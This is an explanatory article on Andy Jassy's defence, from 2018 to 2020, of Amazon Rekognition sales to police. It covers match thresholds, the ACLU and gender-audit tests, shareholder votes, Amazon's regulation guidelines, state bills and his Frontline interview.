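# Andy Jassy on Facial Recognition Regulation and Amazon Rekognition

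## How Rekognition matches faces, and why its sale to police was disputed

Amazon Rekognition is an image and video analysis service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched in late 2016. It can match a face in one picture against faces in others. Andy Jassy ran AWS until July 2021, when he became Amazon's chief executive. Between 2018 and 2020, he defended the sale of Rekognition to police while asking the US federal government to regulate facial recognition. Amazon halted police use of Rekognition in June 2020. Before then, much of the argument was about how often the software misidentifies people and who is responsible for preventing this.

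The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, outside Portland, was the first American police agency known to use Rekognition, according to the Daily Herald. Deputies used to fax a suspect's picture around the office, hoping somebody would recognise the face. Chris Adzima, an information systems analyst for the county, told Government Technology that colleagues had spent about a week discussing how to search their booking photos automatically when Amazon announced the product. According to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff's Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*, Adzima's team uploaded 300,000 mugshots dating back to 2001, and indexing them took about three days. Government Technology gives the start date as December 2016 and the Daily Herald as late 2017, possibly because one refers to a first trial and the other to use by deputies.

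### From a photo to a list of candidates

Suppose a deputy wants to match a face in a still from a shop's security camera. According to AWS's public documentation for the October 2024 version of Rekognition, the software finds the face, crops the head and turns it upright, and converts the crop into a "face vector", a string of numbers that represents the face. It then compares that vector with those in the customer's collection and gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. AWS doesn't supply a collection, so the police have to build one, usually from mugshots.

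The scores for two pictures of the same person can overlap with the scores for pictures of different people. Bad light, a turned head or a blurry camera can lower the score of a true match. Different people can also look alike, and AWS gives the example of two people who differ only in the shape of their eyes and put on the same sunglasses. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which the software reports a match, and Rekognition leaves that choice to the customer.

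Raising the threshold removes false matches, in which the software pairs two different people. It also removes some true ones, because a genuine match from a poor photo may score 93 and be rejected when the threshold is 95. The right setting depends on which error does more harm. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that 80 may be enough for a personal photo collection, since a few wrong pictures in an album hurt nobody. It recommends 99 where accuracy matters, such as in police work.

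A threshold only matters if the police use one. *About-Face*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, distinguishes several ways of showing results. Some systems list the best candidates above a minimum score, and return nobody if no face reaches it. Others list the best candidates however low they score, and POGO reports that Amazon helped Washington County build a system of that kind. If such a list shows five different people, at least four of them are the wrong person.

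The score is also easy to misread. In June 2017, Route Fifty (2017), a news site for state and local officials, reported that Washington County's system identified alleged criminals "with no less than 80 percent accuracy". That figure appears to be Rekognition's default threshold of 80, which does not measure accuracy. AWS adds to the confusion by describing the score as a measure of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, while also saying that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match.

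A score of 99 cannot mean a 99% chance that the match is correct, because that chance depends on facts the software does not have. One is whether the wanted person is in the database. If the man in the shop has never been arrested in the county, every candidate is wrong, including one who scores 99. Another is the size of the database, since each extra face adds another chance of a coincidental resemblance. POGO calls the score a system-specific scale, meaning that a higher number is better evidence than a lower one within the same system, but it is not a probability that a detective could present to a judge.

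### The disclosures and letters of 2018

Police use of Rekognition drew little national attention until May 22, 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails and other records from a six-month investigation. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, the records identified Washington County and the city of Orlando, Florida, as customers. Washington County had built a mobile app that let deputies check a picture against the mugshots. Orlando was trying out a search for "people of interest" in live footage from city cameras. Amazon had offered Orlando free consulting and had given Washington County technical help and advice on good practice. The ACLU asked both places for records of any public discussion before the purchase and for rules on how officers could use the system, but neither identified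 any.

On the same day, a coalition of civil rights groups wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, demanding that the company stop providing the tool to governments. The ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* suggests their main fear was that police could use the software to track protesters, target immigrants or watch whole neighbourhoods. Advice about thresholds could not answer this objection, because a system that made no mistakes would be better at tracking protesters.

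Two more letters to Bezos followed in June. In As You Sow's *Letter from shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018), nineteen investors asked Amazon to stop marketing the product to governments until its board had shown proper oversight and put safeguards in place. They mentioned risks to the share price and to civil rights, and worried about sales to authoritarian regimes. Amazon employees then circulated a letter that went further, calling for Amazon to end police sales and drop Palantir, a data analysis company that worked with the US immigration authorities. Gray's *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (2018) described the letter from a copy obtained by the news site Gizmodo.

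Amazon referred reporters to a blog post by Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS. Wood wrote that customers had to act responsibly or face legal penalties, but that "it is the wrong approach to impose a ban on promising new technologies" because bad actors might one day abuse them. Jassy answered the employees himself later that year.

### The ACLU's test and the 99% advice

In July the ACLU tested Rekognition for false matches, as Snow (2018) describes in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into the software and searched them for the face of every sitting member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33, and the software matched 28 members to mugshots of other people.

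Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress, so a member of colour was roughly two and a half times as likely as a white member to be falsely matched. The ratio is imprecise because there were only 28 false matches, and it may also depend on who was in the arrest photos.

Searching for 535 members of Congress among 25,000 photos takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is about two per million. At that rate, one search of a database the size of Washington County's, which takes 300,000 comparisons, would produce 0.63 false matches on average. If errors fall at random, a little under half of all searches would return at least one wrong person.

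That estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The police leave the threshold at 80.
- Each of the 28 members matched only one mugshot. If some matched several, the true rate is higher.
- The county's photos are about as easy to confuse as the ACLU's. Members of Congress pose for good portraits, while a suspect may appear in a dim video still, and error rates can differ between groups of people.
- The software is the version of July 2018.

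By the same arithmetic, a reported match can be far from a safe identification. Suppose, generously, that in 100 searches at this rate the software never misses a person who is in the database. If half of the suspects are in it, the searches return 50 right matches and about 63 wrong ones, so 44% of the matches are right. If only one suspect in five is in it, 24% are right.

Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. The company first said that it guided police to a threshold of at least 95%, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). On July 27, Wood (2018) wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that 80% was fine for general purposes, but that police should use at least 99% and treat a match as one input among others. The ACLU replied, in a statement carried by GeekWire,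 that Amazon had gone from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours.

Wood had evidence for the higher threshold. AWS had repeated the test at 99 with a database of 850,000 faces and found no false matches. If AWS checked all 535 members of Congress, it made about 455 million comparisons. When a test finds no errors, statisticians commonly take three as the upper limit on the number that chance could have hidden. Three in 455 million would mean at most about 0.002 false matches per search of 300,000 faces. For clear photographs, the threshold therefore makes an enormous difference, and the ACLU's figure is a poor guide to the results of a police force that really uses 99.

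A later test commissioned from an outside laboratory, iBeta, falls in between. AWS reports that at a threshold of 95, the software correctly rejected 99.99988% of pairs showing different people in the worst-performing of six groups defined by skin tone and gender, or 1.2 false matches per million pairs.

| Test | Threshold | False matches per million comparisons | Expected in one search of 300,000 |
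| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACLU, from Snow | 80 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| iBeta, worst group, from AWS | 95 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| AWS's repeat of the ACLU test, from GeekWire | 99 | none found | about 0.002 at most |

The rows come from different photos and software versions, so they do not form a single curve. Still, the iBeta figure is a reason not to treat 95 as safe for a large database, because the laboratory used sharp, well-lit, unobstructed pictures.

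AWS's repeat of the test could not show how many true matches the higher threshold would miss, because presumably no member of Congress was in the mugshot database. Comparitech, a consumer technology site that ran its own version two years after the ACLU, acknowledged this limit. It also found an average of 32 false matches among 530 members at the default threshold of 80, so that setting had become no safer. A threshold of 99 may return no matches for a grainy still, which gives a detective a strong reason to lower it.

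Nothing in Rekognition stopped a detective from setting the threshold below 99%. That figure was only Amazon's advice, and some police departments ignored it. POGO reports that Amazon privately encouraged police customers to use lower thresholds for investigative work, defended this when it became public, and then went back to recommending 99%. Wood compared the threshold to an oven's temperature and thought it "a very reasonable idea" for the government to specify the threshold it wanted police to use.

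Amazon's other defence was human review, in which a search only narrows the list of candidates and an officer then decides. In AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, Michael Punke, the company's head of global public policy, proposed that officers review a match by hand before they interview or detain anyone. This would certainly catch some errors, but the wrong faces that a search returns are lookalikes, which are the hardest for a person to reject. Snow also worried that an officer who has seen a "match" with an arrest record will approach the encounter already biased.

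### The audit of January 2019

The next dispute was about skin colour and gender. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) followed up an earlier audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and added Amazon. In August 2018 they had each product label portraits of members of parliament as male or female. The portraits were chosen to balance men and women and lighter and darker skin. Rekognition mislabelled 8.66% of the faces overall, but 31.37% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. VentureBeat noted that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5%, so greater accuracy was possible with the technology of the time.

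Wood objected in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the audit had tested gender guessing, which is face analysis, while police searches use face comparison. AWS builds the two with different technology and trains them on different data. The think tank ITIF (2019) sided with Amazon and complained that nearly all press coverage had confused them.

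Wood was right on this point. A 31% error rate in labelling gender can't be converted into an error rate for police searches for darker-skinned women.

Wood's remaining objections are weaker. AWS had improved the software in November, but the August audit tested the version customers had at the time. Wood also complained that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold. A threshold can lower the error rate in a test like this by excluding faces that are hard to classify. When IBM repeated the earlier audit on its own product, it counted only results above 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini, who counted every face IBM's software labelled, measured 16.97%.

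AWS also cited its own tests. In one, using more than 12,000 images across six ethnic groups, it found no significant difference in how accurately Rekognition labelled gender, though Wood gave no error rates. In the other, it compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other images and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. This face comparison test is the relevant one for police use, and it is good evidence about clear photos at the recommended threshold. It doesn't show how Rekognition performs at 80% or on camera stills, or whether it misses people from some groups more often than others.

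Joy Buolamwini, the audit's co-author and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, addressed the distinction before a committee of the House of Representatives that May. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) argued that face recognition is one of several face analysis tasks and that lawmakers should regulate them all. Buolamwini added that a random guess at gender is right half the time, whereas a random match among thousands or millions of faces is far less likely to be right. This shows that face comparison is the harder task, but only a direct test can show whether its errors fall on the same people as errors in gender classification.

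Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran such a test on 189 algorithms from across the industry. In one-to-one matching, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times as high as those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. It is harder to say how Rekognition would have done. Wood had written in January that nobody could download Rekognition for testing outside AWS, but had offered to work with the institute on a test that would suit it.

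## What Jassy told employees and asked of the federal government, 2018 to 2019

### The staff meeting of November 8, 2018

Amazon employees waited about five months for an answer to their letter opposing facial recognition sales to police. In October 2018, one of them wrote anonymously on Medium that more than 450 people supported the letter. Jassy replied on November 8 at a company-wide meeting. Two workers told Gizmodo that Amazon screened the questions in advance and provided no microphones. Still, one of the chosen questions, which Bezos passed to Jassy, was about selling the technology to police and other government bodies. It specifically mentioned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants.

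According to the transcript in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*, Jassy said that a company of over 500,000 people would have wide-ranging opinions, and that Amazon felt "really great and really strongly" about Rekognition's value to its customers, including police. He said customers were using it to fight human trafficking, reunite missing children with their parents and prevent theft. He added that people had done evil with computers, but nobody would want to get rid of them. He repeated this comparison in later interviews.

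Jassy relied on AWS's terms of service to prevent abuse. AWS would cut off customers who violated the terms or whom it found to be violating people's constitutional rights. Jassy added that in a democracy it was often the government's job to specify rules for technology, and "if and when that happens, we will abide by those as well". He did not yet ask for a law, and he said nothing about ICE. POGO had revealed earlier that year that Amazon had approached ICE about Rekognition, though ICE told Gizmodo that it had no contract with Amazon specifically for facial recognition.

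An employee told BuzzFeed News that enforcing the terms of service was "only post-mortem", which made it hard to trust that it would prevent harm. The threat of suspension might still deter a county that keeps its other systems on AWS, but only if somebody is likely to discover the misuse. In Gizmodo's report, Kade Crockford of the ACLU asked how Amazon could know about violations if it did not know how customers were using the technology. Jassy had not explained how AWS would look for violations.

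Another employee told Gizmodo that "is this blatantly illegal?" was "the lowest possible standard" for choosing customers. It was especially low in 2018, because no federal law dealt specifically with facial recognition. The Constitution and civil rights law still applied, but it was unclear exactly which searches they prohibited.

By the end of the month, Jassy was describing a more active role for Amazon. He told reporters at an AWS conference in Las Vegas that the company was educating officials about Rekognition and how to regulate it, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon executive defends facial recognition and says company advising government on regulations*.

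### The shareholder votes of May 2019

Amazon tried to keep two shareholder proposals about Rekognition off the ballot at its 2019 annual meeting, but in April the Securities and Exchange Commission told it to allow a vote. CNN (2019) reported that one proposal asked the board to stop selling the software to governments unless an outside evaluation found that it did not contribute to human rights violations. The other asked for an independent study of the risks.

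Shareholders rejected both proposals on May 22. The proposal to stop sales won 2.42% of the vote and the proposal for a study won 27.55%, as GeekWire calculated from Amazon's filing, counting abstentions as votes against. Bezos controlled about 16% of the shares. Excluding his shares, support for the study rises to 37%, according to Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*. Open MIC, which had organised the study proposal, presented the result as a red flag for the board.

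The same adjustment would raise support for the proposal to stop sales to only about 3%, so very few independent investors were willing to give up government customers. The vote for the study is also less striking because it ranked fourth of twelve outside proposals, behind ones on special meetings, sexual harassment and climate change. The proposal to stop sales ranked last of the twelve.

### The Code Conference, June 2019

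Less than three weeks later, on June 10, the journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Jassy on stage at the Code Conference in Scottsdale, Arizona. This time, in remarks published in CRN's *Andy Jassy*, he said it was "totally reasonable" to want more protection and called for regulation by the federal government. "I wish they would hurry up," he added, because otherwise there would be "50 different laws in 50 different states". He also said that AWS had not received one report of police misuse in two and a half years, a claim he later repeated.

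Jassy described the content of the law only briefly:

- The federal government should explain how it wants people to use the technology.
- Misuse should have "real ramifications". AWS could suspend a customer from all its services, but it "can't put people in jail".
- People who run surveillance, with either pictures or video, should have to disclose it.

Jassy's remarks leave most of the difficult decisions to Congress. He did not name any use that the law should forbid. CRN's extracts contain nothing about whether police should need a warrant, whose faces they may search for, or whether companies must let outsiders test their software. Jassy said AWS strongly recommended the 99% threshold to police, but he did not ask Congress to require it.

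Seattle, Amazon's home city, already had a much more specific rule. *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology* (Hellmann, 2019) reports that the city's police adopted a policy in 2014 with input from the ACLU of Washington. Officers could use the software only to compare mugshots with a photo of somebody they reasonably suspected of a crime. A rule like that prevents police from identifying everyone at a protest, whereas a duty to disclose surveillance would let police search for the protesters' faces as long as they told them about the camera.

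Jassy also gave Swisher's audience the answer about ICE that employees had not received in November. RTÉ's *Amazon embraces US government business, despite occasional controversy* quotes him as saying, "Any government department that's following the law, we will serve them." He told Swisher that the country would be in trouble if its government lacked the most modern technology available to companies. Amazon's competitors were more selective. Microsoft had refused to put facial recognition in a California police agency's cars and body cameras, and Google had promised not to sell the technology until it had policies to avoid harmful outcomes.

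Jassy's position is consistent. AWS would defer to the law on which government uses are acceptable, and Congress should make that law clearer. But this meant that AWS would keep selling while Congress did nothing, under laws that Jassy had just agreed might not protect people enough. Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington called the request for regulation a "welcome step", but told Hellmann that the communities most at risk should first be able to refuse the technology altogether.

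### The guidelines and the draft law

Jassy's remarks largely followed guidelines that Amazon published on February 7, 2019, when Punke announced the company's support for a "national legislative framework". AWS listed five numbered points and added a passage on testing. The table compares the points and the passage with what Jassy said in the CRN extracts.

| Subject | Amazon's guidelines, February 2019 | Jassy, June 2019 |
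| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing law | Users must obey it, including the Civil Rights Act and the Fourth Amendment | Customers who violate AWS's terms lose all its services |
| Human review | Officers check a match by hand before they interview or detain anyone | A match is one piece of evidence in a human decision |
| Threshold | 99% recommended for police identification | 99% "strongly" recommended |
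| Police transparency | Regular public reports encouraged | Nothing specific to police reports |
| Notice of surveillance | Visible written notices in public and commercial premises | People should have to disclose surveillance |
| Testing | Independent standards, from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Nothing |
| New penalties | None proposed | "Real ramifications" for misuse |

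Jassy went further than the guidelines on penalties, but not as far on testing and police reports. Neither called for warrants or for limits on whose faces police may search for.

Amazon could also have imposed some of these rules without Congress. AWS writes the contracts for Rekognition, so it could have required police to use a 99% confidence threshold, review matches by hand and publish reports, and suspended those who refused. Jassy told Swisher that AWS could "give very strong guidance", which understates the power he had just described to cut a customer off from every AWS service. But a federal law would also have bound police who bought from Amazon's competitors.

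On September 25, 2019, Bezos told reporters at a reception in Seattle that Amazon's "public policy team is actually working on facial recognition regulation". GeekWire also quoted him as saying that good rules would bring the industry a healthy stability. Bezos did not elaborate, and his words could describe anything from advising lawmakers to writing a bill. The news site Recode reported the latter, and Gizmodo (2019) explained that Amazon would draft a federal law and then try to get lawmakers to adopt as much of it as possible.

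Amazon appears never to have published a draft. Two weeks later it posted a statement of its positions on public issues, in which it urged governments to "work quickly" on a framework but offered only its own guidelines, according to Inquirer Technology's *Amazon calls for government regulation of facial recognition tech* (2019). The January 2021 version still mentioned only "proposed guidelines" (Amazon, 2021). Amazon may have shown lawmakers a draft in private.

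Campaigners were still suspicious. Fight for the Future's *Jeff Bezos brazenly admits Amazon wants to write its own facial recognition* (2019) called the industry's requests for regulation a "trap", meant to calm the public with weak rules and speed up adoption. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in CNN's *Tech companies push for nationwide facial recognition law* (2020) that companies can earn more from facial recognition if it is reformed than if it is banned. That is surely true, but a law that is profitable for Amazon can still protect people. The guidelines are better evidence of what Amazon wanted, and they would have let police continue nearly everything they were doing.

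### Whether a federal law would weaken local ones

Much of the suspicion was about pre-emption, the overriding of state or local law by federal law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Jassy did not say which he wanted. A floor might make states less eager to legislate, but they could still write 50 different laws on top of it, so his complaint suggests he wanted a ceiling.

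Four weeks before the Code interview, San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of facial recognition. Its supervisors voted 8 to 1 on May 14, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by police* (2019). The ban covers city departments but not businesses or the federal government.

That gap is the best argument for Jassy's request. No city can write rules for ICE, and a ban in San Francisco doesn't protect someone whom police misidentify in another state. KUOW's *Amazon* pointed out that a federal law would bind Amazon, federal departments and local agencies.

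The complaint about 50 different laws is weaker. A deputy in Oregon has to follow Oregon's law whatever California does, so differences between states mostly burden companies that sell in all of them. Even for Amazon, the burden depends on what the laws require. If 50 states each required a different accuracy test, compliance could be expensive. If a state bans police use, Amazon loses police customers there but does not have to change the software.

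Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, called Amazon's push "a cynical ploy to undercut" the growing list of state bans, in a statement carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. He probably overstates the danger to bans like San Francisco's. The US Supreme Court has ruled that Congress cannot order local officials to carry out a federal programme, and that federal law can pre-empt state or local law only by regulating private parties. It would therefore be hard for Congress to stop a city from barring its own police from using a product.

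A federal law could more easily override state laws that regulate companies. Illinois, for example, has had a law since 2008 that lets people sue companies over the use of their biometric data. Emory Roane of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, said in MuckRock's *As facial recognition begins to face regulatory scrutiny* that the industry hoped a federal bill would override state privacy laws. In its public statements, Amazon does not ask for this or promise to leave stricter state laws in place.

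### Amazon's response to state and local rules

Amazon had a chance to support a state law before Congress acted. In early 2019 Washington State Senator Reuven Carlyle, whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, sponsored a privacy bill that would have made companies open their facial recognition software to outside testing and, except in emergencies, required a court order for ongoing surveillance. Microsoft lobbied for the bill. Amazon asked for clarifications and changes, including to the testing requirement, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Carlyle said Amazon had "a deep skepticism and concern about meaningful restrictions" but was trying to reach a point where it could support the bill.

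Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared opposition to outside testing with a carmaker objecting to tests of its airbags. Amazon's guidelines, published on the day Carlyle was due to submit a revised bill, supported testing to standards developed by recognised bodies, whereas the bill would have let outsiders choose their own tests. The difference mattered because Amazon had just spent January disputing one such test.

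The bill passed the state senate 46 to 1 but ran into trouble in the house, where a committee made it much stricter. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2SSB 5376* (2019), companies would have had to verify through independent testing that accuracy did not vary at all by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. Few products could have passed, judging by the differences a federal government test found later that year. Microsoft testified in favour of the senate's version, and Amazon is not on the list of witnesses. One argument against the bill was that a federal law, which did not yet exist, would serve consumers better than "a patchwork of state laws". The legislature's summary does not attribute this argument to a particular witness, but Jassy made the same one two months later.

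In April, house leaders removed the bill's contents to keep it alive and invited Microsoft, Amazon, the cable company Comcast and a state business association to negotiate new wording with seven legislators. They met five times in three days, without the consumer, civil rights and police groups that had opposed the bill (Cornfield, 2019, *Seeking compromise on data privacy, Dems found controversy*). No text reached a vote by the April 17 deadline.

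GeekWire (2019) blamed the bill's failure on legislators, Amazon and Microsoft not reaching a compromise. Cornfield stresses that many House members thought the protections were too weak, and that many House Democrats would not accept the facial recognition rules at all. Amazon's reluctance is well documented, but there is no good evidence that Amazon killed the bill, though it did pass up a chance at a common standard. Smith expected Washington's rules to become the global norm in practice, because both Microsoft and Amazon would have had to follow them.

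Amazon's opposition was clearer in Portland, Oregon, where city leaders were considering a ban that would cover businesses as well as the police. Biometric Update relayed a report that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying against the ban in 2019, the first time it had lobbied the city. That is tiny compared with the nearly $17 million Amazon spent on federal lobbying that year across all subjects, but it is direct evidence that the company was resisting a strict local law in the same year that Jassy asked Congress to act quickly. ITIF, the think tank that had defended Rekognition against the January audit, also argued against the ban in the local newspaper. ITIF lists Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, among its members.

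## The Frontline interview, recorded in 2019 and published in 2020

James Jacoby of *Frontline*, a documentary series on the American broadcaster PBS, interviewed Jassy on September 20, 2019. PBS published the remarks in February 2020, so they describe Amazon's position about five months before publication. Jacoby recorded the interview for the *Frontline* film *Amazon Empire*, which left out Jassy's comparison of facial recognition with computers, his account of the 99% guidance and his remark that it was "completely fair" to want regulation. All three are in *Frontline*'s transcript, which gives the fullest version of his case for selling to police.

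### Police access to modern technology

Jacoby asked why Amazon let police departments "experiment" with Rekognition, given the history of problems in American policing and the power officers have. Jassy replied that those who keep communities safe must have "the most sophisticated, modern technology that exists" and that denying it to them was "the wrong optimization". He added that the law already sets what evidence police need for an arrest, whether or not they use facial recognition.

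Police do find the software useful. Washington County officials credited it with dozens of arrests, and a detective who had run several dozen searches found it helpful about 75% of the time, according to *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. But a useful tool can still need restrictions. American police can tap phones, for example, but normally need a court order. The rules on arrest also don't cover everything that worried critics, because an officer can identify a protester without arresting anybody.

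Just before this exchange, Jacoby had quoted Brad Smith of Microsoft on companies that sell to any buyer, whatever the use: "the only principle you're following in practice is the pursuit of profit". Jassy answered that Microsoft's technology "may be immature, I don't know", and that AWS audited its own and kept improving it. This was a good retort, but it missed Smith's point. In an NPR interview carried in WKMS's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Discusses The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith said the technology was not ready for one police agency's plans "regardless of where you buy it from".

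That agency, in California, wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and take anyone who matched a suspect in for questioning. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities more often than others, because developers had trained the software mostly on white and male faces, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019). Jacoby overstated this as a refusal to sell to any police force. Smith had described refusing one use, and Microsoft did supply a prison, where he thought the software was likely to identify people correctly because there were few of them.

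The arithmetic supports Smith's distinction. At the iBeta laboratory's rate of 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, one search of 2,000 prisoners would produce an average of 0.0024 false matches, compared with 0.36 for a database the size of Washington County's. Almost everyone on a prison's cameras is in its database, whereas very few drivers at traffic stops are wanted suspects. Most roadside matches could therefore be wrong even if the software rarely made a mistake.

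Jassy could have replied that a detective's search for one shoplifter is very different from scanning every driver. That would have been a fair defence of Washington County, but it supports allowing some police uses and forbidding others, a distinction missing from Jassy's principle about modern technology.

### The comparison with computers

Jassy had told employees in 2018 that nobody would want to get rid of computers just because some people misuse them. He expanded on this to Jacoby, saying that people have used servers to break into systems and steal data, but that the world would be very different if it had banned servers. He credited facial recognition with reuniting hundreds of missing children with their parents and saving hundreds of trafficking victims.

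Jassy was right that the possibility of misuse is not enough to condemn a technology. But Jacoby had asked about a narrower demand, from scientists who wanted Amazon to stop selling to police until there was a suitable law and either auditing or public oversight. Amazon could have stopped those sales and still let charities search for missing children.

The comparison also leaves out who uses the tool and for what purpose. Computers have many uses, and breaking into one is usually a crime. But police can do harm with a face search even when they use it as intended, by identifying a protester or adding an innocent lookalike to a list of suspects. The people in the police database had no say in this, and a mistake can put them in jail.

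A closer comparison would be with the criminal records that police already search by computer. Officers sometimes abuse those too, but hardly anyone wants to abolish them. Police forces generally control access to the records and can punish officers who snoop, so this comparison supports rules rather than a ban. Washington County's four-page policy on Rekognition required a link to a crime and prohibited mass surveillance and monitoring people for their religion, race or political activities. It also made exceptions, including for a "significant threat to life". But the sheriff's office had written the policy itself, and nothing required other departments to adopt one like it.

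### Two and a half years without a report of misuse

Jassy's main evidence was that AWS had received no reports of police misuse in more than two and a half years. This was his answer to Anima Anandkumar, a principal scientist at AWS from 2016 to 2018 who later signed the scientists' letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

Anandkumar complained that nobody had "battle-tested" the software. In Frontline's *Anima Anandkumar*, an interview recorded in August 2019, she explained that software trained on well-lit pictures of celebrities, for example, may do much worse on the badly lit pictures police often have. She wanted companies to find out where customers would use a product and test it in those conditions. Like Buolamwini, she pointed out that labelling gender is easier than identifying a person, but only a direct test could show whether errors in one predict errors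 in the other.

A good record in the field would have answered Anandkumar, but nobody was checking the results. In Washington County, deputies did not have to mention a face search in their arrest reports. They logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, but a public records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned facial recognition. "We don't tell people how we catch them," a detective told the Post. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had not tested Rekognition either. An official there said that other companies with similar cloud systems had managed to take part in its tests, and Amazon said it was redesigning parts of Rekognition so that the system could be tested too.

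Suspects can't challenge a facial recognition search they don't know about. In 2015, two undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 of crack cocaine from a man, and one of them photographed him while pretending to be on the phone. According to the ACLU's *Florida Is Using Facial Recognition to Convict People*, an analyst ran the pictures through a statewide system, which returned several possible matches with Willie Lynch at the top. The Associated Press' *Trial exposes law enforcement use of facial recognition* (2016) reports that Lynch found out by having the detectives questioned under oath. Boghani (2020), in *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement*, notes that his arrest report had not mentioned the search. A defendant who asked fewer questions might never have learned of it. According to Criminal Legal News, the analyst testified that the system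 rated matches with stars and that Lynch had one. The software was not Amazon's, and the case does not prove that Lynch was the wrong man.

The strength of the lack of reports as evidence depends on how likely people are to report a misuse. If each misuse has a one in twenty chance of being reported, ten separate misuses would produce no reports about 60% of the time (0.95^10), while a hundred would almost certainly produce at least one. Jassy's record of no reports is therefore decent evidence against widespread misuse but very weak evidence against a few hidden cases.

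Jassy thought misuse of Rekognition was easy to report, because AWS received complaints about other kinds of misuse "all the time". But a company attacked from an AWS server can often trace the source, while a man in a police line-up has no way to tell which software the police used to pick him.

Jacoby asked how the public would learn of abuse without knowing how many departments used the technology. "I don't think we know the total number of police departments," Jassy replied. He explained that customers could combine AWS's 165 services however they liked. A moment earlier, he had said that the number was not large. If so, there had been few opportunities for misuse, which makes the clean record less impressive.

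### The 99% guidance and the threat of suspension

Jassy argued that AWS's own safeguards were strong enough for it to keep selling while Congress decided on a law. He repeated the 99% guidance and said that AWS would suspend any customer from its whole platform if it had "documented proof" of misuse.

Jassy defined misuse in two ways. Early in the interview, he described it as violating people's civil liberties "and violating the law". Later, he described it as using the technology illegally "or" in a way "that we think is impinging people's civil liberties". Only the second definition would let AWS cut off a police force for something legal.

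Neither version clearly covers a department that ignores the 99% guidance. Jacoby told Jassy that he had spent time with one, which took five possible faces from each search but did not treat them as probable cause for an arrest. He did not name it, but the description fits Washington County. Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017) described a system there that returned up to five faces with more than 50% similarity. Chris Adzima, who built it, told the Post that he had removed the scores and made it always return five faces, because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had done something wrong. In early 2019, the sheriff's office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold."

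The sheriff's office had a reasonable defence. One of its slides showed a correct match that scored only 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have rejected. The office also prohibited investigators from taking enforcement action on a match alone. Five faces is also a short list by police standards. According to an expert affidavit published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2019), New York's police system produced 200 or more.

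Amazon had dismissed the ACLU's test because the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who did the same were not using Rekognition irresponsibly. The company would not say whether it tracked its customers' thresholds. Washington County's deputies were allowed to search with artists' sketches of suspects. Amazon told the Post that this broke no rules, but that it expected reviewers to "pay close attention to the confidence of any matches", although the deputies could not see the confidence scores.

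Jassy told Jacoby that the "vast majority" of the police users AWS knew about followed its guidance, and that "when they're not, we have conversations". Many may have followed it, but Washington County, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged when Gizmodo published its report, did not. There is no sign that any conversation between Amazon and the sheriff's office led to a suspension.

### Sales to foreign governments

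Jassy also said Amazon would sell facial recognition to any foreign government that US law allows American companies to do business with. Jacoby raised the example of Bahrain, which has a history of cracking down on dissidents and where AWS had expanded. Jassy repeated that AWS would cut off any customer in "documented cases" of illegal use or harm to civil liberties.

The documented-misuse standard is weakest in repressive countries, although there is a good argument for letting an elected government, rather than a cloud computing company, decide which countries are off limits. A repressive government can make it legal to identify and jail its critics, so AWS would have to judge misuse by its own view of civil liberties, and the people with the best evidence might be in prison. Microsoft had made that kind of judgement before a sale, when it refused to put facial recognition on cameras across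 a foreign capital.

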